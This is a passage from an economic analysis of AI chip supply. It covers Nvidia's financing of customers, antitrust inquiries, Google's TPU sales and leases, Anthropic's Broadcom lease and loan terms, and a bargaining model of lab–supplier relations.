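Nvidia also sells the networks that connect its chips. Its data center networking revenue more than doubled in fiscal 2026, from $13.0 billion to $31.4 billion, while revenue from the chips and systems rose by 59%. For every dollar customers spent on Nvidia's chips and systems, they spent 19 cents on its networking, up from 13 cents a year earlier. Nvidia estimates it can now earn about $40 billion from each gigawatt of data center capacity, compared with $18 billion two generations ago.

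Part of this growth has a technical reason. A Vera Rubin rack joins 72 GPUs so tightly that they work almost as one machine, and Nvidia designs the chips and the links together. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told analysts that customers could still "mix and match". But a customer who fears losing its place in the queue for chips may hesitate to buy a competitor's switches, even if Nvidia never makes this a condition. The sales figures don't show whether customers prefer Nvidia's network or are afraid to refuse it.

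### Money for selected customers

Nvidia now also decides which customers get financial help. The table lists the main kinds of help in its filing for July 2026, which also covers a guarantee Nvidia signed in August.

| Support | Amount | What Nvidia gets in return |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI labs, clouds and other companies | $99 billion held, $25 billion more promised | Part ownership |
| Promises to rent neoclouds' unsold capacity | $36 billion | Chip sales and a share of some rental revenue |
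| Guarantee of lease and power payments for OpenAI | Up to $105 billion | A site that uses Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively for 20 years |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' leases | $3.5 billion | Data centers that can take its chips |

The rental promises help neoclouds that want many small customers to borrow money. A bank usually wants a data center to have one large tenant with a long contract before it will lend. Nvidia instead promises, typically for six years, to pay for part of the capacity if nobody else does. As an invented example, suppose Nvidia guarantees $2 per chip-hour and the neocloud finds a startup willing to pay $3. The neocloud rents to the startup, and Nvidia owes nothing for that chip and may receive a share of the extra dollar. If the market price falls to $1.50, Nvidia has to pay the $2.

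The OpenAI guarantee covers SB Energy's planned 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio, where the first buildings should open in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia can take over the lease, have the landlord look for another tenant, or have the site put up for sale. Nvidia would then have a say in who uses the data center as well as who gets the chips. The agreement also excludes Google's TPUs, and presumably OpenAI's own Jalapeño chip, from most of the site.

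Nvidia says it offers the financing because labs are growing faster than their credit allows. This is surely true, but Nvidia can't fill its existing orders, so it has no immediate need to finance new ones. It could sell the same GPUs to Microsoft or Meta without taking any risk. The financing makes more sense if Nvidia cares who its customers are, or expects supply to catch up with demand by the time the Ohio buildings open.

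### Antitrust inquiries

Nvidia reports that competition authorities in the European Union, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea have asked about its "efforts to allocate supply" and its investments in companies that develop AI models. None of them is known to have ruled on how Nvidia allocates chips.

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's broader practices for years, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026). It is also reviewing Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says officials are asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware) also mentions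 concerns about pressure on customers. The deal could matter for custom chips if Nvidia made the platform's models easier to run on its own GPUs than on TPUs or Trainium.

Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a startup that designed its own inference chips, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. In a separate inquiry, US officials are examining whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid an antitrust review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). The license is not exclusive, so other companies could in principle use the technology. But Nvidia now sells systems based on it, and buyers have probably lost an independent alternative. In November, the news site Semafor counted three Justice Department proceedings that could involve Nvidia, one of them an antitrust investigation (Seyfferth, 2026).

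France's competition authority said in July that its long investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The authority is examining whether GPUs for games and GPUs for data centers are separate kinds of product. The answer affects Nvidia's measured market share, since authorities calculate shares within a defined market.

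China's antitrust regulator has gone furthest, publishing a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the conditions under which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. US export controls had required Nvidia to offer weaker chips in China, and the regulator considered this unfair discrimination against Chinese customers. The finding concerns how Nvidia allocates chips, but the US government was largely responsible for that decision. The Chinese government has also blocked many of the H200 chips that the United States licensed for export, and those that reached China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

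An authority that wanted to limit Nvidia's discretion would have to choose the replacement rule carefully, because filling orders strictly by size or by the buyer's credit rating would put the hyperscalers first.

### How an alternative helps buyers who stay

A credible alternative can help a buyer who never uses it, because it improves the buyer's outside option (what the buyer would get if no deal were made). Let V be the most that a unit of computing power is worth to a lab, a the price of the same computing power on another company's chip, and k the cost of switching, spread over each unit. The highest price P that Nvidia can charge is

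P = the smaller of V and a + k.

If V is 150 and the lab has no alternative, Nvidia can charge up to 150. If the lab could rent TPUs at 80 and switching would cost 10 per unit, Nvidia can charge no more than 90. The lab then saves money even if it buys only GPUs. But if Google has no TPUs to spare this year, the lab can't credibly threaten to switch, and the limit goes back to 150. During a shortage, an alternative mainly helps buyers who have already reserved capacity.

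Nvidia also has a reason to hide any concession it makes. A 10% price cut for all customers would have cost it $10.8 billion in data center revenue in the October quarter. Investing in one lab or guaranteeing its lease doesn't lower the price for anyone else or reduce Nvidia's gross margin.

In November 2025, SemiAnalysis argued that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips without deploying any TPUs, because Nvidia preferred to invest in the labs rather than cut its prices. Nvidia then planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The full investment would equal $10 billion per gigawatt, or 25% to 40% of the $25 billion to $40 billion that Nvidia earns from a gigawatt of its recent systems, a range that includes SemiAnalysis's 30% estimate.

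That figure overstates what OpenAI saved. By August 2026 Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in all the frontier labs combined, while OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts, worth $300 billion to $480 billion to Nvidia. Even if the whole $50 billion had been a gift to OpenAI, the discount would have been 10% to 17%. But Nvidia received shares in return, so its investment was a discount only if it paid more than the shares were worth. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion in gains on its shareholdings in the first half of fiscal 2027.

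Two other deals are better evidence that alternatives matter. Anthropic had grown mainly on TPUs and Trainium. According to Nvidia, it agreed in November 2025 to use Nvidia's systems at scale for the first time, starting with one gigawatt. Nvidia invested in Anthropic as part of the same partnership, so it was seeking business from a lab that could clearly do without its chips.

The Ohio guarantee is the other. Nvidia would hardly need to obtain 20 years of near-exclusivity from a customer that had no other supplier, and the guarantee was costly. Reports of it in July helped push the annual price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default from 0.40% to 0.82% of the insured amount, according to an investor quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. At the higher rate, insuring $105 billion would cost about $860 million a year, and an insurer would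 presumably charge OpenAI more than Nvidia. The guarantee was valuable to OpenAI, but in return OpenAI gave up some of the ability to use other suppliers that had helped it get the deal.

### Prices, margins and growth since 2025

If custom chips had already weakened Nvidia much, its sales should be growing more slowly or its prices falling. The company's accounts show no sign of either. The table combines the results Nvidia published in November with earlier quarterly reports and its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027.

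| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth over a year | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 62% | 73.4% |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | 73% | 75.0% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 85% | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 106% | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | 91% | 71–72% |

The forecast fall in margin seems to come from the higher price of memory, as Kress said, rather than from competition. At a 75% margin, a system that sells for 100 costs 25 to make. If more expensive memory raises the cost to 28.5 and the price stays the same, the margin falls to 71.5%, the middle of the forecast. If Nvidia then raises the price to 103.5, it again earns 75 per system, a margin of about 72.5%. Nvidia expects a margin of 72% to 73% in the next fiscal year, after its price increases take effect, which suggests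 that it will pass the whole extra cost on to customers and earn as much per system as before. If it feared losing those customers to TPUs, it would probably absorb more of the cost.

Large buyers have won one visible concession, the right to pay later. Tunguz (2026) notes in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* that the average time Nvidia waits for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter, and suspects that Nvidia will have to lend more to customers who cannot pay for their own growth. That may happen, but Nvidia attributes this increase to large agreements with customers that have strong credit ratings, which it sometimes gives between 90 days and a year to pay. The concession is modest. At 5% interest, paying 15 days later is worth about 0.2% of the price, and a year later about 5%.

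The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore counts against B1 as an account of what has happened so far, at least on prices. It is a weaker guide to what will happen when the shortage ends. As long as Nvidia can sell every GPU it makes, it can easily replace a customer who leaves, and even a strong competitor would barely affect its financial results. Nvidia's financing of the labs suggests that it is already preparing for a time when customers are harder to replace.

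### Why Nvidia builds up smaller clouds

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are among Nvidia's best customers but are also developing replacements for its chips. Nvidia gets little or nothing from a gigawatt that Google fills with TPUs, but about $40 billion from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin at a neocloud, and perhaps another sale when the equipment wears out. Kress described the market beyond the hyperscalers as "customers with no interest in designing their own custom silicon".

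This gives Nvidia a reason to favor smaller buyers even when a hyperscaler would pay the same price. Nvidia says it helped CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale build their businesses, and it expects neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. It is also working with CoreWeave on more than 5 gigawatts of new data centers by 2030, according to Nvidia's results for January 2026. So Nvidia's control over who gets chips, which is the problem in argument B, may have made ownership of computing power less concentrated than it would otherwise be.

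Nvidia's ability to do this is limited. Hyperscalers accounted for 56% of its data center revenue in the October quarter, and they pay reliably without guarantees. Nvidia also chooses which neoclouds to support, so the others may find it harder to compete than before. The neoclouds it supports depend on it for chips, credit and sometimes to rent capacity that no one else takes, so they have good reason to be careful about installing other companies' chips. Ownership can therefore spread across many companies while most of them still rely on Nvidia.

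### What happens if that power weakens

If custom chips eventually reduce Nvidia's power, smaller buyers could gain, because hyperscalers would need fewer GPUs and Nvidia would have more to sell to everyone else, probably on better terms. But smaller buyers could also lose. Nvidia funds its investments and guarantees from very large profits, and if those profits shrank, neoclouds and independent labs could lose the support of the one large supplier with a strong interest in keeping them in business.

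A moderate loss of power would probably not have the second effect. If Nvidia had charged 10% less for everything in the October quarter, its operating income would have fallen from $77.5 billion to about $66 billion, which is still more than it has invested in all the frontier labs combined. It would also have a stronger motive to support other customers, because it would need them more as the hyperscalers bought less. The danger is a steep fall in demand for GPUs, which would reduce Nvidia's income just as neoclouds failed to rent out their capacity and asked it to make the payments it had promised.

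So far the evidence favors the more hopeful outcome for smaller buyers, though not in the way argument B predicts. Nvidia's data center sales to customers other than hyperscalers nearly tripled in the year to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer, whose figures imply growth of about 70% for hyperscalers. A low starting point makes the smaller customers' growth look stronger, because the same figures imply that sales to them had dipped slightly in the autumn of 2025. Still, Huang said in Nvidia's August results that a single lab had driven the building boom a year earlier, whereas several labs were now expanding.

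Smaller buyers got more GPUs because Nvidia's total supply grew very quickly and because Nvidia worked to find and finance them. Custom chips probably helped indirectly by giving Nvidia a reason to do that work. The hyperscalers did not free up these GPUs, since they bought far more than the year before. Nvidia did not have to lose any power for this to happen, and it has not withdrawn its support from neoclouds and labs as a group.

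The effect on ownership is small. If custom chips make up 40% of new capacity, each percentage point of Nvidia's sales that shifts from hyperscalers to others lowers the hyperscalers' share of new capacity by 0.6 points. Their share of Nvidia's data center revenue fell from 59% in the July quarter of 2025 to 56% in the October quarter of 2026, which at that rate would lower their share of new capacity by a little under 2 points. The shift may have paused, because in that last quarter Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by 23% and its sales to everyone else by 18%.

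## Custom chips sold or leased outside the designer's cloud

Every GPU that Nvidia sells to a neocloud adds to the computing power that companies other than the hyperscalers own. Before 2026, TPUs and Trainium chips added little or nothing to it, because Google and Amazon kept nearly all of them. Argument A rests on the assumption that they will continue to do so, so that more custom chips mean more computing power for their designers. But Google has begun putting TPUs in other companies' data centers and selling them outright, and Anthropic is about to lease a very large number of them through Broadcom. How much this weakens the argument depends on what Google gives up in each kind of deal.

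### A scale of openness

Besides legal ownership, a chip's designer can hand over the operation of the machines, the job of supplying the compilers and other software that make the chip run well, and the decision about who gets the next generation. The table lists the arrangements from most closed to most open.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Who controls the chip's software | Who allocates the next generation |
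|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used only by the designer | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer |
| Rented in the designer's cloud | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer |
| Placed in a partner's data center | Designer, partner or investors | Partner | Designer | Designer |
| Leased from the design partner | Design partner or investors | Data center company | Designer | Designer and design partner |
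| Sold outright | Customer | Customer or a contractor | Designer | Designer |

The owner and the operator change from row to row, but the designer keeps the software and most of the say over future chips.

Meta's MTIA is in the first row and Amazon's Trainium is still in the second. Google's TPUs are now in every row except the first. Some deals fit two rows. For example, Google could sell TPUs outright to an investor who rents them to Meta.

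### Fluidstack and Google's guarantees

In 2025 Google explored placing TPUs beside Nvidia's GPUs in neoclouds' data centers. Its talks with two of them, CoreWeave and Crusoe, produced little, according to The Information. Google turned instead to Fluidstack, a data center startup, to help deliver TPUs to Anthropic, and guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt for the project.

A startup like Fluidstack needs long leases and large loans, and landlords and banks have good reason to doubt that it can pay. With the guarantee, they can collect from Google if Fluidstack fails. Nvidia also provides guarantees for some neoclouds, but a bank that takes over a failed company's GPUs can rent them to almost anyone, while far fewer companies have software ready for TPUs. According to The Information, Google has had to be more active in financing than Nvidia was because TPUs lacked an existing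 market.

Google gave up little power in this deal, even though Fluidstack operates the machines. Google designed the chips, picked the host and took on much of the financial risk.

Other investors have since begun to pay for the chips. Apollo (2026) announced in June that the first $35 billion from its financing platform with Broadcom and Blackstone would fund more than 1 gigawatt of capacity. Installation at Fluidstack's sites was due to begin in the middle of the year, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom, Apollo, and Blackstone launch platform to deploy 20GW of AI infra*. Fluidstack is still the operator, but Google no longer has to finance the hardware.

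### Google's sales of TPU systems

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April 2026 that the company would begin delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers". Jander's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* quotes the full statement, in which Pichai attributes the demand to AI labs, capital markets firms and high-performance computing.

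Deliveries began in the second quarter. Constellation Research reports that Alphabet expected a relatively small part of the revenue from its existing sales agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. By the third quarter, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, was calling TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to revenue growth, according to Haranas.

Google does not say how much it earns from selling TPU systems. Google Cloud's total revenue rose from $24.8 billion in the second quarter to $30.7 billion in the third, so unless the rest of the business shrank, TPU system sales grew by at most $5.9 billion. The increase was probably much smaller, since Kurian said Google Cloud's growth was very strong even without those sales. Even $5.9 billion would be less than 6% of Nvidia's data center revenue in its October quarter.

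Most of the more than 100 "significant" TPU customers Kurian counted probably also rent TPUs in Google's cloud, since they start there and Kurian described their move to their own systems as still to come. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, likewise wrote in July that the TPU was only beginning to turn into a hardware business.

Google has a financial reason to sell now. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026), a direct sale brings in revenue earlier, but a chip kept in the designer's own cloud can produce more revenue and free cash flow over five or six years. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the quarter it delivered its first systems. A buyer also supplies its own building and electricity, which Google is short of. If Google again had plenty of cash, buildings and electricity, it would have less reason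 to sell.

### Crux AI and Meta

Crux AI, a cloud company that the investment firm Blackstone and Alphabet announced in May 2026 and launched in September, will also own TPUs. Blackstone holds a majority stake and is investing $5 billion. The plan is to have 500 megawatts of TPUs running in 2027. Campbell writes in *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* that Blackstone promised to buy the chips and sell computing from them, so Google will no longer own these TPUs.

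500 megawatts is about 490,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio Epoch AI used for the TPUs and GPUs in Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. That is more than half of what CoreWeave owned at the time. Newer TPUs probably provide more computing power per megawatt.

Crux is independent of Google in ownership but otherwise closely tied to it. Its chief executive, Benjamin Treynor Sloss, joined Google in 2003 and came to Crux from there, and its only announced product is Google's chip. Most of its money is borrowed, and ten banks agreed to lend it $22 billion (BFM Bourse, *Blackstone et Alphabet obtiennent 22 milliards de dollars pour financer Crux AI*). At the end of November, before any of its capacity was online, Crux was asking to raise the loan to as much as $29 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan*).

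The loan is secured on the chips and on Crux's contracts with customers. That favors customers who can sign for years and are certain to pay, and Meta seems to be one. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Meta is close to leasing about 375 megawatts for five years, three quarters of what Crux plans to offer in 2027. That would leave about 125 megawatts for everyone else.

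Reports about Meta and TPUs are easy to confuse, because they concern three different deals:

- Meta has already signed a multi-year agreement, worth billions of dollars, to use TPUs through Google Cloud. 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026), a story from a Chinese financial news agency, traces this to reports from April.
- The lease from Crux was still under negotiation on December 2, and its terms could change.
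- A further agreement with Google Cloud, which could also be worth tens of billions of dollars, was unsigned on the same date.

In all three cases, Meta would rent TPUs rather than own them. It has also been exploring its own cloud business to rent out spare capacity. A startup might then rent a TPU from Meta, which rents it from Crux, which bought it from Google.

Crux will lower Google's share of the world's chips, but if the lease goes through, most of the benefit will go to another hyperscaler that already owns chips. An independent lab that could not get TPUs from Google will have one more company to ask, but that company will have little left to offer in its first year.

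### Amazon's plan to sell Trainium

Amazon does not seem to have shipped any Trainium chips to an outside data center yet. In June it was in talks to sell them to other companies, according to *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips* (Curry, 2026). EconoTimes still described the sales as a plan on October 31, and Bloomberg reported on November 29 that Amazon was preparing for them.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, estimated in his annual shareholder letter that the company's chips, which then brought in $20 billion a year, could bring in $50 billion on the open market. Jander reports that the $20 billion covers Amazon's general-purpose processors and networking chips as well as Trainium, though Curry applies both figures to Trainium alone.

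For now, Amazon offers Trainium only through AWS, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have signed up for gigawatts of capacity. Customers have already reserved most of the Trainium chips Amazon can get, so selling any would leave AWS with fewer to rent out. EconoTimes reports that Amazon weighs the choice between selling and renting differently than Alphabet does.

### Anthropic's $125 billion lease

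Anthropic is moving far more TPUs out of Google's data centers than Crux. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, starting in 2027 and mostly in the United States. Jander puts the capacity at 3.5 gigawatts.

The prospectus shows how Anthropic will use such capacity. In a program called Anthropic Direct, partner companies find the sites, secure the power and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini reports that Anthropic's rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. That is an average of $25 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

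The $125.2 billion rent is roughly what 3.5 gigawatts of chips should cost. Apollo's first $35 billion paid for a little over 1 gigawatt, and at $35 billion per gigawatt, the rent would pay for about 3.6 gigawatts. The lease therefore probably covers most or all of the capacity Anthropic announced in April.

Broadcom has Google's design manufactured and leases the equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. But Broadcom does not want to keep so much hardware on its books. In October three banks and Blackstone committed $63 billion to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction. It will buy accelerators and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). The vehicle will therefore legally own a large part of the fleet.

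If the rent stops, the banks have first claim on the equipment and Blackstone has second claim. Broadcom also supports the equipment's resale value up to the amount the banks lend. Suppose the vehicle still owes the banks 50 when Anthropic stops paying, and the used chips sell for only 35. Broadcom would presumably have to make up the other 15, while Blackstone would recover nothing from the sale. (The numbers are invented, since Broadcom's announcement does not give the split between the lenders.)

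This makes Broadcom depend on Google too. A used TPU is worth little to a buyer who cannot get good software for it, and Google writes that software.

### Broadcom's loan to Anthropic

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the rent. Each time rent is due, Anthropic can cover part of it with a note, a written promise to pay later, so it never receives the loan as cash. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, $1 billion of postponed rent grows to about $1.56 billion in five years.

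The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, but that would give Broadcom only a small stake. Anthropic could be worth $2 trillion once its shares trade, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story on KSL, and $42 billion is about 2% of that. Broadcom's influence over Anthropic comes from supplying the hardware.

Anthropic does not expect to issue any notes before its public offering. The offering was still pending when Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 17, so the company had probably not borrowed any of the loan by then.

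KSL reports that some missed payments or other breaches would make a substantial part of Anthropic's remaining rent due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it. Notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period carry 13% interest. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

These terms could turn a temporary cash shortage into a much larger problem. If Anthropic paid the rent evenly and defaulted after a year, about $100 billion of rent would remain. If half of that fell due immediately, Anthropic would owe $50 billion, most of the roughly $59 billion that its public offering would raise at the middle of the proposed price range. The actual share may be higher or lower. A cloud contract can also bind a lab for years, but Broadcom would be demanding payment as both Anthropic's lessor and its lender.

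### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "potential conflicts of interest" because Broadcom both supplies its hardware and helps finance it. Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could affect whether Anthropic gets enough computing power. Broadcom gains from a higher rent as a supplier, but as a lender and possible shareholder it needs Anthropic to stay able to pay. These interests conflict most when Anthropic is in financial trouble, because Broadcom could then protect itself by enforcing the lease.

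Anthropic also competes with Google and OpenAI for Broadcom's packaging capacity. In a shortage, Broadcom might prioritize the customer that pays most, or the one whose failure would cost Broadcom most.

For now, that second consideration favors Anthropic. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments at about 39% of Broadcom's revenue and about 4% of Alphabet's. Losing Anthropic would badly hurt Broadcom, while Google could replace it fairly easily. Broadcom also has no AI model to protect, so it lacks the motive for foreclosure that Google might have.

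It is harder to tell whether the lease is a good bargain. Anthropic expects "long-term economic advantages" from the program, but Rijo reports that the published contracts omit the price per pod (a large group of connected TPUs), so outsiders cannot compare the rent with what Google Cloud would charge.

Anthropic also takes on the risk that the buildings will not be ready, which Google used to bear for it. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" chips but wondered whether customers could install them on time, according to CRN. Tan also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming hyperscalers. Under this lease, Anthropic will own neither the chips nor the buildings, though it may use as much computing power as a hyperscaler.

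### The neoclouds that declined

In the spring of 2026, executives of Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave told The Information that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon. Neoclouds like these would be the obvious companies to rent TPUs to smaller customers, since renting out chips is their whole business.

Marc Boroditsky of Nebius said that 99% of the demand it sees is for Nvidia's GPUs and that the few customers who ask for TPUs are often former Google employees. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that the largest users of TPUs, including Google itself, are also among the largest buyers of GPUs. He argued that even if Nvidia's share of demand fell from 99% to 90%, a cloud company would still do best to concentrate on that 90%.

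The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because Nebius sells access to GPUs, so a customer who wants TPUs has little reason to contact it. Anthropic alone is leasing gigawatts of TPUs, and Nebius's inquiries include none of that demand. All three companies also depend on Nvidia for chips and investment. Lambda's finance chief, Chuck Fisher, said "We bleed green at Lambda," referring to Nvidia's color.

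Still, Robbins's argument would hold for a neocloud with no ties to Nvidia. A cloud company that buys GPUs can rent them to nearly any AI developer and can find another tenant if one leaves. With TPUs, it would depend on a few large tenants, who can also rent directly from Google. Boroditsky expects this to change if new cloud software makes it easier to run the same work on several kinds of chip.

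Google is not trying very hard to reach small customers, because it is short of TPUs and a few large buyers take less effort to support than hundreds of small ones. Outside Google's own cloud, most of the capacity that can be traced to a user is going to Anthropic and Meta, which were both already renting TPUs from Google. Oracle, which plans to rent out TPUs, has a much broader range of customers, so it may do more for smaller companies than Crux will.

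### What customers gain when chips leave Google

These deals are large enough to affect who owns the world's computing power. Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts and Crux's 500 megawatts come to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents at the 2025 ratio, nearly the computing power of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025. In the formula for the hyperscalers' share, the deals lower c, the fraction of custom chips that hyperscalers own. The capacity will take time to install, and Google will keep adding TPUs of its own, so the net effect on ownership may be small.

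Sales and leases reduce the designer's ownership of chips when a customer or an investor takes title. Hosting the chips in another company's building doesn't reduce it by itself. If Google still owned the TPUs in a Fluidstack building, it would have changed only who keeps them running.

Control over chips Google has already delivered also becomes less concentrated, but this depends on how long the customer can keep them. Google can't take back a TPU it has sold or move Anthropic's leased chips to Gemini during a shortage. Anthropic's five-year lease covers most of the period in which a chip earns money. A customer with a five-year cloud contract may have much the same security until the contract ends, so part of the benefit comes from the length of the contract rather than from leaving Google's cloud.

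None of these deals gives a customer much control over the next generation of chips. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports that Google released four new TPU systems in a single year. Google decides how many of them outsiders can have. Owning older chips gives a customer little protection if the designer refuses to supply new ones. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing about 2.5-fold per year, a lab that has 10% of it and gets nothing new will have 4% after one year and 1.6% after two.

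When Anthropic leases chips through Broadcom, it still relies on Google for the design and the compiler, but it now relies on Broadcom for delivery, credit and the terms of default. This is probably better for Anthropic, because Broadcom is not a competitor and earns a large part of its revenue from Anthropic. A smaller lab would not have the same bargaining power with Broadcom.

The financing is also becoming concentrated. Blackstone owns a majority of Crux, is an anchor investor in Broadcom's financing platform, and is a lender to the company that will own many of Anthropic's chips. It can influence which labs get the money to lease TPUs at this scale, even though it doesn't sell AI models.

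A lab needs a chip designed around its own models to depend less on Google's plans. OpenAI has one, called Jalapeño, and The Information reports that Anthropic has been in talks with Samsung about manufacturing a custom chip. Samsung makes both logic and memory chips, so such a chip might also reduce Anthropic's dependence on Broadcom and TSMC.

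## Bargaining between AI labs and their suppliers

OpenAI has designed a chip and Anthropic has begun work on one, but for the next few years both labs will run mostly on rented or leased computing power. The terms they get depend on what the lab and the supplier could each do without the other. According to argument B, labs will choose among suppliers and get better terms (B3), while according to argument A, they will come to depend on companies that compete with them (A4). A simple bargaining model helps show when each argument is likely to be right.

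### Splitting the gain from a deal

Suppose a lab and a cloud company can create a gain of 100 by working together and have to agree on how to divide it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash derived a solution from a few conditions, including that the two sides waste none of the gain and that they differ only in their alternatives. Each side gets its outside option plus half of whatever remains. If the lab's outside option is u and the supplier's is w, the lab gets

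L = u + (100 − u − w)/2.

Suppose a lab and its supplier have 100 to divide, and each gets what it could get elsewhere plus half of whatever remains. If neither has an alternative, each gets 50. If the lab could get 60 elsewhere and the supplier has no alternative, the lab gets 60 plus half of the remaining 40, or 80. If the lab could get 20 elsewhere and the supplier could get 70, only 10 remains to be split, and the lab gets 25.

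| Situation | Lab's outside option | Supplier's outside option | Lab gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has an alternative | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A second chip design can do the work | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| The same, but moving costs the lab 30 | 30 | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| Chips are scarce and other customers are waiting | 20 | 70 | 25 | 75 |
| Chips are plentiful and few customers are waiting | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |

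The second design is worth 30 points to the lab, but the cost of moving halves that. Scarcity matters more. A lab that could get 80 points in normal times gets 25 in the shortage. It loses 20 because its own alternative is worse and 35 because the supplier's is better. The same custom chips can therefore support B3 in one year and A4 in another.

The split depends on the theory of bargaining. Some economists count an outside option only if it beats what its owner would get without it, so a lab that could get 60 elsewhere gets 60 instead of 80. The model also assumes that both sides can wait equally long. A lab that is losing customers because it has too few chips can't wait as long, so it will probably settle for less.

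### Hold-up

A lab's bargaining position can get worse after it has chosen a supplier. Suppose a deal is worth 100, the lab could get 60 elsewhere, and the two sides split the difference evenly, so the lab expects 80. It then spends 15 on adapting its models to the supplier's chip. Moving to the other chip would now cost 40, which lowers its outside option to 20. If the supplier reopens the negotiation, the lab gets 60, or 45 after the cost of adapting, which is less than the 60 it could have had elsewhere. Economists call this hold-up, and a lab that expects it will refuse to adapt its models unless a contract fixes the terms first.

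Suppliers face hold-up too. Amazon filled a campus in Indiana with Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. If few other customers had software for Trainium, Anthropic could have demanded a discount once the buildings were full. This risk is small during a shortage, when other customers are waiting, but grows when the shortage ends.

A long contract with minimum payments protects both the lab and its supplier, but only for the capacity it covers. A lab can also protect itself by keeping its models running on several kinds of chip, or by selling its supplier a stake, so that harming the lab would reduce the value of the supplier's own investment. Anthropic has used all three of these protections.

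### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and moves work among them with its own software. The prospectus describes this capacity as "a single, fungible pool", as quoted in Rijo's (2026) *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Adding another kind of chip may be getting easier. Anthropic used Claude to adapt its software to AMD's chips in one weekend, according to a July 2026 headline on Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial news site that published 鲍's *Anthropic自研芯片落子*. If AI can do this work so quickly, switching chips will become cheaper for other labs too, and hold-up will be less of a threat.

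The spending and dates for the three clouds in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The rest of the table comes from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Spending | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
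| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. When it moves a job from Trainium to TPUs while it is still below Amazon's minimum, it pays Google for the job and owes Amazon the same amount as before. Software that runs on both chips therefore gives Anthropic bargaining power over its next contract and over capacity above the minimums, but not much over what it has already promised to buy.

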